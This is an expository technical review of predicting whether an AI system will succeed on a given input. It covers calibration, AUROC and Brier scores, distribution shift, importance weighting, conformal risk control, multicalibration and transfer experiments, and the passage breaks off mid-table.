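# Does the predictability of an AI system, measured on benchmarks, survive in deployment?

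## Success predictors and the gap between a benchmark and real use

A success predictor, which some researchers call an "assessor", is a model that estimates how likely a particular AI system is to succeed on a particular input, for instance by answering a question correctly or finishing a task. The AI system is called the subject system. Researchers usually fit the predictor to benchmark results, which are called the source data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring each attempt. With a good success predictor, an operator can decide whether to give each input to the system, pass it to a person or refuse it.

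The estimates are useful only if they hold outside the benchmark, where users ask questions that no test writer thought of and suppliers replace the underlying model. Some researchers also want buyers to choose AI systems partly by how well someone can foresee their failures, even if average accuracy is somewhat lower. A buyer who accepts lower accuracy because a system's failures were predictable on benchmarks gains nothing if its failures in real use follow no pattern.

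### From test results to a refusal

*IntroLM* (2026) states the problem in its simplest form. For a fixed language model, each prompt x gets a label ℓ, which is 1 if the model's output meets some standard of quality and 0 if it doesn't. The success predictor estimates P(ℓ = 1 | x) from the prompt alone. Training it requires a large set of labeled prompts.

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) applied this to an actual decision. They tested early language models, including four sizes of GPT-3, on data wrangling (converting messy dates, names and phone numbers into a standard format). For every attempt they recorded a description of the model, a description of the input and a score, which was 1 if the output matched the target exactly. The input description was crude, consisting mostly of 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether the text contains digits or begins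 with a lower-case letter. They trained a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) to predict the score from about 194,000 of these records and held back another 38,000 for testing. They kept all records of the same input on one side of that split, so that no test input also appeared in the training data.

The researchers then refused every input for which the forest predicted less than a 1% chance of success. On the GPT-3 test records, this removed 5,340 inputs, more than a fifth of the total. GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of them, 46% of all its failures, and had answered the other 226 correctly, fewer than 2% of its correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 55% on all inputs to 69% on those that remained.

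This works well for saving computing costs, but the probabilities are inaccurate. The forest gave each of the 5,340 refused inputs less than a 1% chance of success, yet 226 of them (4.2%) were successes. So even on held-out data from the same benchmark, the estimates at the bottom of the scale were too low by a factor of more than four. That does little harm when the only penalty is a lost answer. An error of the same size at the top of the scale would be serious for an operator who treated "99% likely to succeed" as a safety margin.

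### Measuring a success predictor

The standard measures are easiest to understand with a small example. Suppose a town council uses an AI system to answer residents' questions, and a success predictor estimates beforehand the probability that the system will answer each one correctly. The ten invented questions below are sorted from the highest predicted probability to the lowest. For each row, the last two columns show the results if the council accepts every question down to that row and refuses the rest.

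| Question about | Predicted probability | Answer | Share accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library opening hours | 0.95 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| Paper collection day | 0.90 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| Price of a parking permit | 0.85 | correct | 30% | 0% |
| Moving a permit to a new address | 0.80 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| Reporting a broken street lamp | 0.75 | correct | 50% | 20% |
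| Changing schools in mid-year | 0.65 | correct | 60% | 17% |
| Hiring the sports hall | 0.50 | correct | 70% | 14% |
| Planning rules for a shed | 0.30 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| Tax reduction for a shared flat | 0.20 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| Appealing against a tax bill | 0.10 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates: of the inputs given 80%, about 80% should succeed. Here the top five predictions average 0.85 and four of the five answers are correct; the bottom five average 0.35 and two are correct. That is about as close as five inputs can come. (A real check needs far more data.)

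Discrimination is how well the predictor ranks successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 success-failure pairs and the predictor orders 21 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.875. All three misordered pairs involve the permit question, which has a prediction of 0.80.

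The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − vᵢ)², where vᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. The predictions in the table score 0.125, and more than half of that comes from the permit question. A predictor that gave every question 0.6, the overall success rate, would score 0.24.

The council has to choose an acceptance threshold, the predicted probability of success above which a question goes to the system. At a threshold of 0.5, coverage (the share of inputs accepted) is 70%, and selective error (the error rate among accepted inputs) is one in seven, or 14%. The council could also start from the error rate it will tolerate. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called the predictably valid region, the largest share of inputs that an operator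 can accept while selective error stays within a stated tolerance. This region covers 70% of the questions at a tolerance of 20%, but only 30% at a tolerance of 10%, because the system gets one question wrong that had a high predicted probability of success.

Halving every prediction in the table doesn't change their order, so AUROC is still 0.875. But the highest prediction is now 0.475, so a council that keeps its threshold at 0.5 refuses everybody. A predictor can rank inputs as well as before and still produce bad decisions, and keeping the threshold fixed doesn't prevent this.

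### What the predictor has to go on

Success predictors differ in the evidence they use. The random forest above used the input and a few facts about the model. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, reserve the word "assessor" for this external kind of predictor, a separate model that is trained on the test results of one or more systems and gives its estimate before the subject system runs. An outside auditor can build an assessor without access to the subject system's internals. But anything missing from the assessor's description of the input can't affect the estimate.

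A developer with access to the model can also use its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes a prompt, to predict whether it will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced a word, and trained linear probes (small classifiers) on them. On maths questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor using word frequencies and 0.61 for one using only question length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, answering once per question, question length scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68.

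It is also unclear how much of the signal in a model's activations is missing from its text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with a separate, fine-tuned text model 48 tokens (words or parts of words) into the reasoning, on attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored 0.758 and the text model 0.770. The sample had only 45 wrong answers, so the uncertainty is too wide to tell which is better.

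The remaining option is to predict success from the system's own confidence or its finished output. In the data-wrangling study, Zhou and colleagues compared their forest with the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to its own answers. GPT-3's probabilities were slightly better (a Brier score of 0.110 against 0.135), and much of the gap came from the forest's poorer calibration. However, the operator has to run the model to get these probabilities, or to produce an output that a verifier can check, so neither method saves computing costs. Where the output is an action, the verifier's check may also come too late.

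Another way to predict success is to ask the model for a probability before it starts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this on 1,140 Python programming tasks, which the models then attempted. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't, so they showed discrimination without calibration. The newest models tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer current.

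A follow-up experiment measured this in money by offering each model nine jobs in a row. The model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, with even odds that it could do the job. GPT 4.1 barely changed how often it accepted and ended with a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half and made money. Its AUROC did not improve, so the gain came from something close to a better threshold for accepting jobs.

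### Why a system that always fails is perfectly predictable

A success predictor can have a low Brier score because the system it predicts almost always fails, so the score alone does not show which system is better to use. If a system gets everything wrong, a predictor that gives every input a success probability of 0 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0. (AUROC is undefined, since there are no successes to rank.) The data-wrangling results include a case close to this. The smallest model that Zhou and colleagues tested was right 1.8% of the time, and the forest's Brier score on it was 0.005. On the largest GPT-3, which was right 69% of the time, the score was 0.125.

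Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), make the same point with a system that routes customer complaints to one of five departments. They define predictability here as the share of complaints for which the best possible predictor correctly predicts whether the routing is right. A router that is always right and one that is always wrong both score 1. Their table gives a router that picks at random a score of 0.20, which looks like an error. By their definition it should be 0.80, because a predictor that always forecasts a wrong choice is right four times in five. The corrected figure strengthens the warning, since it means a bad router is easy to predict even when it chooses at random.

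So predictability means little without accuracy. The definition of the predictably valid region accounts for both. If a system always fails, its region is empty, because there are no inputs that an operator could accept within any reasonable tolerance.

### The proposal to prefer foreseeable failures

The same paper is the fullest statement of the view that buyers and developers should care about predictability in its own right. It argues that general-purpose AI has outgrown the older goals of building systems that are provably correct on every input or probably correct, meaning good on average. It calls instead for "predictably valid" systems, meaning that someone can say in advance where they will work. "Valid" covers whatever outcome matters, including safety. The paper argues that trust, liability and human control all depend on this predictability, because a driver must be able to tell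 when the car will fail in order to know when to take the wheel.

Their main illustration is a set of six imaginary self-driving systems, each valid on 62.5% of journeys. Some fail on winding roads, or in fog, or in a simple combination of the two, and a predictor with those two features can foresee the failures. Others fail in no such pattern. The paper turns this into a definition:

Q(p, E, F) = min over p̂ in F of the expected value of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

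Q is unpredictability, measured as the error of the best available predictor. E is a distribution over inputs i, systems s and users u, and p gives the true chances of each outcome. F is the family of predictors we can build, and S is a score such as the Brier score, which compares the prediction p̂ with the actual outcome v. Q need not be zero. If an outcome is random with a 70% chance of success, even a predictor that knows this chance exactly has a Brier score of 0.21 on average.

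Zhou and colleagues argue in one place that "all else being equal, more predictable AI systems are preferable", which is hard to dispute, but their abstract makes the much stronger claim that predictability "should be prioritised over performance". They acknowledge that predictability can conflict with accuracy and suggest weighing the two together. Their example comes from a contest for AI agents in simulated animal-cognition tasks, where an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much harder to predict. They say a buyer who plots accuracy against predictability could prefer Juohmaru.

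A system with predictable errors can be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose the council can choose between two products, Alder and Birch. Alder answers 75% of questions correctly, and its errors follow no pattern that any predictor can find. Birch answers 60% correctly, but all its errors are on tax questions. If the council tolerates at most 5% errors, it can't use Alder unsupervised, because about a quarter of the answers will be wrong in any selection of questions, but it can use Birch unsupervised for everything except tax.

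This argument depends on E. The paper defines unpredictability for a system together with a particular distribution of inputs and users, and that distribution differs between a benchmark and deployment. If Birch's errors spread to other topics after launch, the council will have the less accurate product and no safe zone. Zhou and colleagues list whether predictability survives deployment at larger scales as one of the big challenges ahead.

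### Five things that can change after the benchmark

Distribution shift means any difference between the source data and the inputs, outcomes or system encountered in use. Its several kinds harm a success predictor in different ways and need different remedies. The council's help desk can illustrate all of them.

The mix of inputs can change. In the week after the council posts its tax bills, the share of questions about tax rises from two in ten to six in ten. The system handles each question as well as it did before, but tax questions are harder, so overall accuracy falls and the council has to refuse more people.

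The problem is harder when the chance of success changes on inputs that look the same to the predictor. Suppose the council moves paper collection from Tuesday to Friday. Residents ask about it in the same words as before, so the predictor still gives the question a 0.90 chance of success, but the system still answers "Tuesday", which is now wrong. Coarse features make this more likely. For example, a predictor that only checks for digits and slashes treats 03/04/2026 the same whether an American wrote it to mean March 4 or a Briton wrote it to mean 3 April.

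The subject system can change. The supplier may install a new version overnight, or the council's staff may rewrite the standing instructions or connect a search tool. Even changing one setting can matter. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the model GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on maths questions rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of their linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64 (a non-linear probe still reached 0.76). They appear to have trained a new probe for each setting, so the drop shows that the model's success was harder to predict at high effort, but not how well a probe trained at low effort would work there.

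The definition of success may differ between test and use. The benchmark marked an answer correct if it matched a reference text, whereas the council cares whether the resident still has to phone the office afterwards. Such differences are easy to miss when they result from technical choices. For example, some coding benchmarks count a problem as solved if any of five attempts works. A predictor fitted to those labels will overestimate the chance of success for a user who gets a single attempt.

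Finally, users respond to the predictions. Suppose the council's website shows the probability next to each answer and refuses questions that score below 0.5. Some residents will reword a refused question until it gets through, even if the new wording doesn't make a correct answer more likely. Others will see a run of high probabilities and start bringing harder problems. The predictor then partly determines which questions people ask, and no benchmark compiled before launch can contain those questions. Zhou and colleagues' examples include people who adapt their requests to a model's earlier successes and failures, and they list the causal loops that predictions create as an open theoretical problem.

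## What theory says about predictions when the inputs change

A predictor outputs a(x), an estimate of P(V = 1 | x). V is 1 if the subject system succeeds and 0 if it fails, and x is all the information the predictor has about the input, which could be a topic label, the full text or the model's activations. Whether a(x) remains accurate in deployment depends heavily on what x leaves out.

### When a new mix of inputs is harmless

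Deployment may change how often each input x occurs without changing the chance of success for any given x, which statisticians call covariate shift. If a(x) is exactly right for every x, the predictor stays calibrated under any such shift. Inputs with a prediction of 0.8 each have an 80% chance of success, so any mixture of them succeeds 80% of the time. The AI system's overall accuracy may fall, but each individual estimate stays correct.

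Real predictors are rarely right for every x. Many are calibrated on a benchmark only because their errors cancel. Suppose the council's system answers 90% of short questions about parking permits correctly, but only 50% of long ones. The benchmark has equal numbers of each, and the predictor sees only the topic. The success rate it learns is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

On the benchmark this is perfectly calibrated. But 80% of the questions that residents send are long, so the true success rate in use is

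0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The predictor still gives every permit question 0.70, which is 12 points too high, even though the system has not changed. A predictor that also used length would give 0.9 or 0.5 depending on length, and would still be calibrated.

In general, if z is a feature that the predictor doesn't see, then

P(V = 1 | x) = Σ P(V = 1 | x, z) P(z | x), summed over the values of z.

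The residents changed P(z | x), the share of long questions within the topic. This is harmless covariate shift for a predictor that uses question length, but for one that uses only the topic, the chance of success given x has changed. So nobody can call a shift harmless without knowing which features the predictor uses.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measured a case with almost the same numbers. They estimated how likely each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was to be correct, and adjusted the estimates until they were calibrated on every topic. Among computer-security answers with an estimate of 70–80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6%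 for the rest. By these figures, about 39% of the answers were in the less accurate group. If that share doubled in deployment and both rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall to about 59% while the average estimate stayed at about 76%.

Difficulty is often the missing feature. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark score as an average of a model's success rates at each level of difficulty, weighted by how many questions the benchmark has at that level. They prove that if the gap between two models' success rates changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the benchmark misstates the overall gap by at most L × W, where W is the average distance the benchmark's questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the intended mix. Of the 25 benchmarks they analysed, 10 were at least a tenth of the scale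 away from an even spread. The even spread is only their neutral default, though, and the questions real users ask may be further from it or closer.

A change in the mix of questions can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a rival system correctly answers 75% of short permit questions and 60% of long ones. It scores lower than the first system on the benchmark (67.5% against 70%) but higher on the residents' questions (63% against 58%).

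### Reweighting the benchmark

An operator who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it. Importance weighting counts each benchmark input in proportion to how much more common it is in use. With p_s(x) for the frequency of x in the source data and p_t(x) for its frequency in use (the "target"), the weight is

w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x)

and for any quantity ℓ, such as success or squared error,

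E_t[ℓ] = E_s[w(x) ℓ].

In the permit example, short questions have a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and long ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted success rate on the benchmark is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. This is the true success rate in use, and the council found it without marking any answers to residents.

Reweighting works only if every input that can occur in use is also possible in the source data, a condition that Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If no benchmark question includes a photograph of a parking ticket, the weight for such questions has a zero in the denominator, and reweighting the other questions cannot show how the system handles such photographs.

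Even with overlap, uneven weights waste data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

n̂ = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

With 500 short and 500 long benchmark questions, the weights above give n̂ = 735, a modest loss. But if only 50 of the 1,000 benchmark questions were long, each would need a weight of 16 and n̂ would fall to 78. Those 50 questions would have 80% of the total weight. Capping large weights makes the estimate steadier, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping generally introduces bias.

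Operators usually have to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input x a probability p̂(x) of being new, the input's weight is p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)), up to a constant that cancels. This needs new inputs but no marked answers. In their experiment, one classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1, which made the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. I expect this problem to be worse for prompts than for the five numerical measurements they used, because a good text classifier may separate exam-style questions from residents' emails almost perfectly.

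Weighting by a few features is easier. If only the mix of topics and lengths has changed, and questions of the same topic and length are worded as before, the council can compute its weights from topic and length alone. It needs both, because weights based only on topic would be the same for short and long permit questions and would leave the permit estimate at 70%.

Reweighting the benchmark results doesn't help when the chance of success given x has changed. Suppose a software update cuts the system's success rate on long questions from 50% to 30%. The true success rate in use is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, but the weighted benchmark still gives 0.58 because all its results come from before the update.

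### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming that the predictor's probabilities are right. Suppose the council's system sends each complaint to one of five departments, and the council wants a shortlist that contains the right department at least 90% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 99 complaints that played no part in training and whose right department the council knows.
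2. Give each a score for how badly the right answer fits the system's output, such as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right department.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. (With n complaints and a tolerated error rate α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new complaint, shortlist every department whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

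The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old complaints and the new one is equally likely. The new complaint's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however good or bad the system is, but a poor system produces long shortlists.

The 90% is an average over all complaints. The shortlist could contain the right department for every short complaint but for only 80% of long ones. That averages 90% if the two are equally common, but drops to 84% if 80% of new complaints are long. A guarantee for each individual input would avoid this, but Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical predictions, any method that gave one for all possible distributions would need intervals of infinite expected length.

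### Conformal risk control

An operator with a success predictor needs an acceptance threshold instead of a shortlist. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any bounded loss that can only fall as a setting λ becomes more cautious. Here λ is the acceptance threshold, and the loss is 1 if the operator accepts an input and the system gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on n marked examples and B the largest possible loss. The rule is to choose the lowest λ for which

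(n / (n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next input is then at most α. If the threshold were chosen with the next input's result included, the average loss over all n + 1 cases would be at most α. Under exchangeability, each of those cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the new one's expected loss would also be at most α. The operator can't see the new result, so the extra term B/(n + 1) counts it as the maximum loss, B. This makes the threshold at least as strict, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

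For the ten council questions in the earlier table and α = 0.2, the rule requires (errors accepted + 1)/11 ≤ 0.2, which allows one accepted error. The council can therefore accept the seven questions with predictions above 0.30.

However, this limits the share of all questions that the council accepts and the system gets wrong, but not the selective error, which is the share of accepted questions that the system gets wrong. If the council accepts 70% of questions, a 20% limit allows a selective error of up to 29%. If it accepts only 20% of questions, every accepted answer could be wrong.

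Selective error can't simply replace the loss in the formula, because it doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises. In the council's table it is 14% with seven questions accepted, 25% with four and zero with three. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise and fall like this, the rule's expected loss can be close to the maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold, but this can make the rule very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which means roughly that one extra example makes little difference to the result, and that a steadily falling loss is only one way to get it.

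When exchangeability holds, the guarantee is accurate. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that an image model missed, using 1,000 images for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%. But splitting a dataset at random makes the two parts exchangeable, so the test doesn't measure how well the limit would hold for images from a new hospital.

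### Conformal guarantees under a known shift

Benchmark questions and real requests are usually not exchangeable. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how a lack of exchangeability affects prediction intervals, using 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time on test data from the same distribution, but 82.2% of the time when the researchers resampled the test data to favour certain inputs.

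Their remedy combines conformal prediction with importance weighting. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the n + 1 cases an equal say in the cutoff. The weighted version gives case i a share of

w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where x is the new input and the sum runs over the n old ones. With the true weights, the intervals contained the true value 90.8% of the time, and with weights estimated by a classifier, 91.0%. Results varied more from one trial to the next, and the smaller effective sample size explained the extra variation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a matching result for conformal risk control when the weights are known, but leave estimated weights to future work.

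The new input's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, which is why the new input's weight matters. If its share of the total weight exceeds α, the cutoff also becomes infinite and the shortlist contains every department, so the guarantee still holds but is useless. With 1,000 old complaints of average weight 1 and α = 0.1, this happens once the new input's weight passes 111.

The weighted guarantee also needs the new mix of inputs to be independent of the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses this condition and describes methods for cases where it fails. The condition fails when residents reword a question until the system accepts it, because the threshold for acceptance came from the calibration data. To correct for that, the council would have to know how its threshold changes what people ask.

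When the shift is unknown, theory can at best give an upper limit on the expected loss. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case comes from another, the expected loss is at most α + B × TV. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. (Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more general bound, but it adds up this distance over all n calibration cases and quickly becomes too loose to use.) In the permit example TV is 0.3, so a limit of 10% could become 40%. TV covers changes in outcomes as well as inputs, so an operator can't measure it from inputs alone.

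### Calibration within many groups

Unlike importance weighting, which needs a sample of the new inputs, multicalibration prepares for many possible mixes in advance. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They were worried about a lender who gives everyone in a poor community its average chance of repaying. Those predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to its creditworthy members. The topic-only predictor makes the same mistake with short questions.

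A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated within every one of them. That is, for every group S in the collection and every predicted value v,

|P(V = 1 | a(x) = v, x in S) − v| ≤ ε

with an allowance for values that are too rare to check. Groups can overlap, so one question may count as long, about parking and written in capitals. The usual algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are furthest off, moves them to the observed success rate, and repeats until no large error remains.

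Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, connected this to changes in the mix of inputs. If the chance of success given x is unchanged, the average error in use equals a weighted average error on the source data:

E_t[V − a(x)] = E_s[w(x)(V − a(x))]

If fitting makes the right-hand side small for a whole family of weighting functions, the predictor's average error will be small for every new mix whose weights belong to that family, including mixes nobody had seen at the time. In the permit example, fitting short and long questions separately is enough. The predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 then average 0.58 for the actual residents, and their average would be just as accurate for any other proportion of short to long questions.

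Kim and colleagues' result needs only multiaccuracy, a weaker property than multicalibration, in which the average prediction is right for each group. Multiaccuracy keeps an estimate of overall accuracy reliable when the mix of inputs changes. An acceptance threshold also needs the inputs just above it to succeed as often as predicted, which full multicalibration provides. If inputs with a prediction of 0.8 succeed 80% of the time in each of several separate groups, the rate stays at 80% when the proportions of those groups change. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem on when multicalibration itself carries over to a new mix of inputs.

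The protection is only as good as the list of groups. *HappyMap* (2023) states the favourable case: the ratio between new and old frequencies must belong to the family of functions used in fitting. If users differ from the benchmark in some way that no group captures, such as writing in a second language, the guarantee doesn't apply. Small groups are also expensive. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound, the number of marked examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. (They improve on this bound later in the paper.)

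More informative groups can help even without a shift. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning to their topic groups, the Brier score on held-out data from four benchmarks improved by 4.5% to 15.0%. But the model produces this reasoning only when it runs, so these groups can't help an operator who must decide before then.

### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

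Every method so far assumes something about how the new setting differs from the old one. Garg and colleagues prove that such assumptions are unavoidable. Even someone who knew the source distribution and the distribution of users' inputs exactly could determine a classifier's accuracy in use only if further assumptions fixed the relationship between inputs and correct answers. For an arbitrary classifier, estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

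In the paper-collection example, the residents' questions and the system's answers are the same whether or not the council has changed the collection day, so no one can calculate from them whether the answers are still right.

Two plausible assumptions can also give very different estimates from the same data. Garg and colleagues compare covariate shift with label shift. Under label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, but the mix of inputs that goes with each outcome stays the same. Their example uses two bell curves, but the permit questions can also illustrate the comparison, with success or failure as the outcome. In the last two columns below, 80% of residents' questions are long.

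| | Benchmark | In use, under covariate shift | In use, under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of short questions | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on short questions | 90% | 90% | 22.5% |
| Success on long questions | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Overall success | 70% | 58% | 7% |

Long questions may be more common because residents now write longer ones, which is covariate shift, or because the system now fails much more often and long questions were always common among its failures, which is label shift. A council that sees only the questions can't rule out either explanation. It may find 7% implausible, but that judgment comes from what it knows about the system. Marking a few dozen answers would show which explanation is right.

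Methods that need no labels can still work well when their assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues propose one that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the model's error rate on the source data. The share of new inputs below that threshold is then the estimated error rate in use. On several standard image and text datasets, the estimates were off by an average of between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points. They were less accurate when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups. On one set of images of living things, they were off by about 4 points with familiar subgroups and 11 with unfamiliar ones. The method beat the competing methods in both cases, but an operator without labels wouldn't know which case applied.

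### When ranking survives and calibration fails

The table also shows that good calibration and good discrimination need not occur together. A predictor that assigns 0.9 to short questions and 0.5 to long ones has an AUROC of 0.74 on the benchmark.

Under label shift, its AUROC is still 0.74, because AUROC compares the predictions for successes with the predictions for failures, and the distribution of predictions within each group hasn't changed. But calibration is much worse. Questions with a prediction of 0.9 now succeed only 22.5% of the time, and if a council accepted every answer with a prediction above 0.8, more than three-quarters of those answers would be wrong. The council can correct the predictions by estimating just one number from marked answers, because the odds of success have fallen by the same factor, 31, for both kinds of question.

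More generally, the predictions still rank questions about as well as before if the new chance of success is a rising function of the old prediction and the mix of predictions doesn't change too much. A stricter marking standard might produce such a function if it lowers every success rate without changing which questions are harder. Recalibration can then estimate the new function.

Under covariate shift, by contrast, the predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 are still exactly right, but AUROC falls to 0.63, because most questions are now long and the predictor gives every long question the same probability. If residents sent only long questions, AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance, even though calibration would still be perfect. With the current mix, a threshold of 0.8 still gives 90% accuracy on accepted questions, but coverage falls from 50% to 20%. Recalibration can't recover the lost coverage,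 because the probabilities are already correct. The council would need a predictor with features that separate easy long questions from hard ones.

Both properties can fail together when the success rate changes for some inputs but not others. After the council moves paper collection to Friday, the system always answers the collection question wrong, even though that question has one of the highest predicted chances of success. The rest of the ranking is as good as before. Applying a single correction to all the probabilities would also lower the estimates for library hours and permits, and the collection question would still rank near the top.

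## Experiments that test success predictors on unseen tasks and benchmarks

A success predictor may lose its ranking, its calibration, both or neither when the inputs change. Researchers can check this before deployment by fitting the predictor to some of their benchmark results and testing it on the rest. The outcome depends heavily on how they divide the data.

### Three ways to hold back data

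The easiest test holds back individual questions at random, so the predictor is trained on many others from the same source. This resembles a help desk where residents keep asking about the same topics in the same way.

In a harder test, researchers hold back whole tasks. For example, a chemistry benchmark may include describing molecules, interpreting chemical names and predicting reaction products. A researcher can fit the predictor to the first two tasks and test it on the third. The subject and style are familiar but the kind of work is new, as when the council adds planning applications to a help desk that already handles parking.

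Tests that hold back whole benchmarks are harder still, because subject matter, format and marking can all change at once. A buyer who fits a predictor to public benchmarks and applies it to one business's requests faces the same difficulty. Real use can differ even more, because benchmark questions are self-contained and have agreed answers, the AI system being tested usually stays the same throughout the experiment, and nobody rewords a question after a refusal. A predictor that fails on unseen benchmarks is therefore unlikely to work in deployment, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

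The random split also inflates a predictor's score by rewarding it for recognising which benchmark a question comes from. Suppose a system answers 98% of the questions in one benchmark correctly and 35% in another, and the test has equal numbers from both. A predictor that uses only the benchmark's identity has an AUROC of 0.85. Yet it gives all questions from the same benchmark the same probability, so it is useless to an operator who receives only one kind of request. Holding back whole benchmarks removes this shortcut, because the predictor has no data on how the system performed on the new one.

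### The first transfer tests

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. The models did this well on the kinds of question they had trained on. The skill partly carried over to other tasks, but the probabilities there were poorly calibrated. Those models are now several generations old, but later experiments with quite different predictors also showed partial transfer.

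Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, predicted success from outside the model. They also wanted to spare operators the cost of testing every new model on thousands of questions, so they compared two designs. A specific predictor serves one language model and learns from that model's results on the whole training set. A generic predictor serves many. It describes each model by its right and wrong answers to the same 100 reference questions, and learns from earlier models how such a record relates to success elsewhere. When a new model comes out, the operator runs it on the 100 reference questions and nothing more. (Larger reference sets brought little improvement.)

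Both designs described a question mainly by its embedding, a list of numbers computed from the text so that similar texts have similar numbers. The researchers took 4,285 questions with a plain right or wrong answer from HELM-Lite, a general benchmark suite with results for 30 language models. They also assembled 22 reasoning datasets with 37,529 questions and ran 14 OpenAI models on them, the last of which was a GPT-4 version from January 2024. They also tested the generic predictor on models it had not learned from. On the reasoning datasets it learned from older OpenAI models and was tested on GPT-4, and on HELM-Lite it learned from other companies' models and was tested on those from Anthropic and Meta.

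On randomly held-back questions, the specific predictor always had a higher AUROC than the generic one, but usually by a small margin. The researchers then held back seven blocks of related questions, one at a time, and compared the generic predictor with two simpler ones. One used none of the new model's answers, and the other used only its 100 reference answers.

| Collection | Material held back | Test questions | Result |
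|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning datasets | Arithmetic | 14,943 | Some predictive power remained |
| Reasoning datasets | Causal reasoning | 11,648 | Weak for all methods; a simpler predictor beat the generic one |
| Reasoning datasets | Logical, spatial, analogical and similar reasoning | 10,938 | Weak for all methods; a simpler predictor beat the generic one |
| Reasoning datasets | World knowledge and common sense | 8,481 | Neither simpler predictor beat the generic one |
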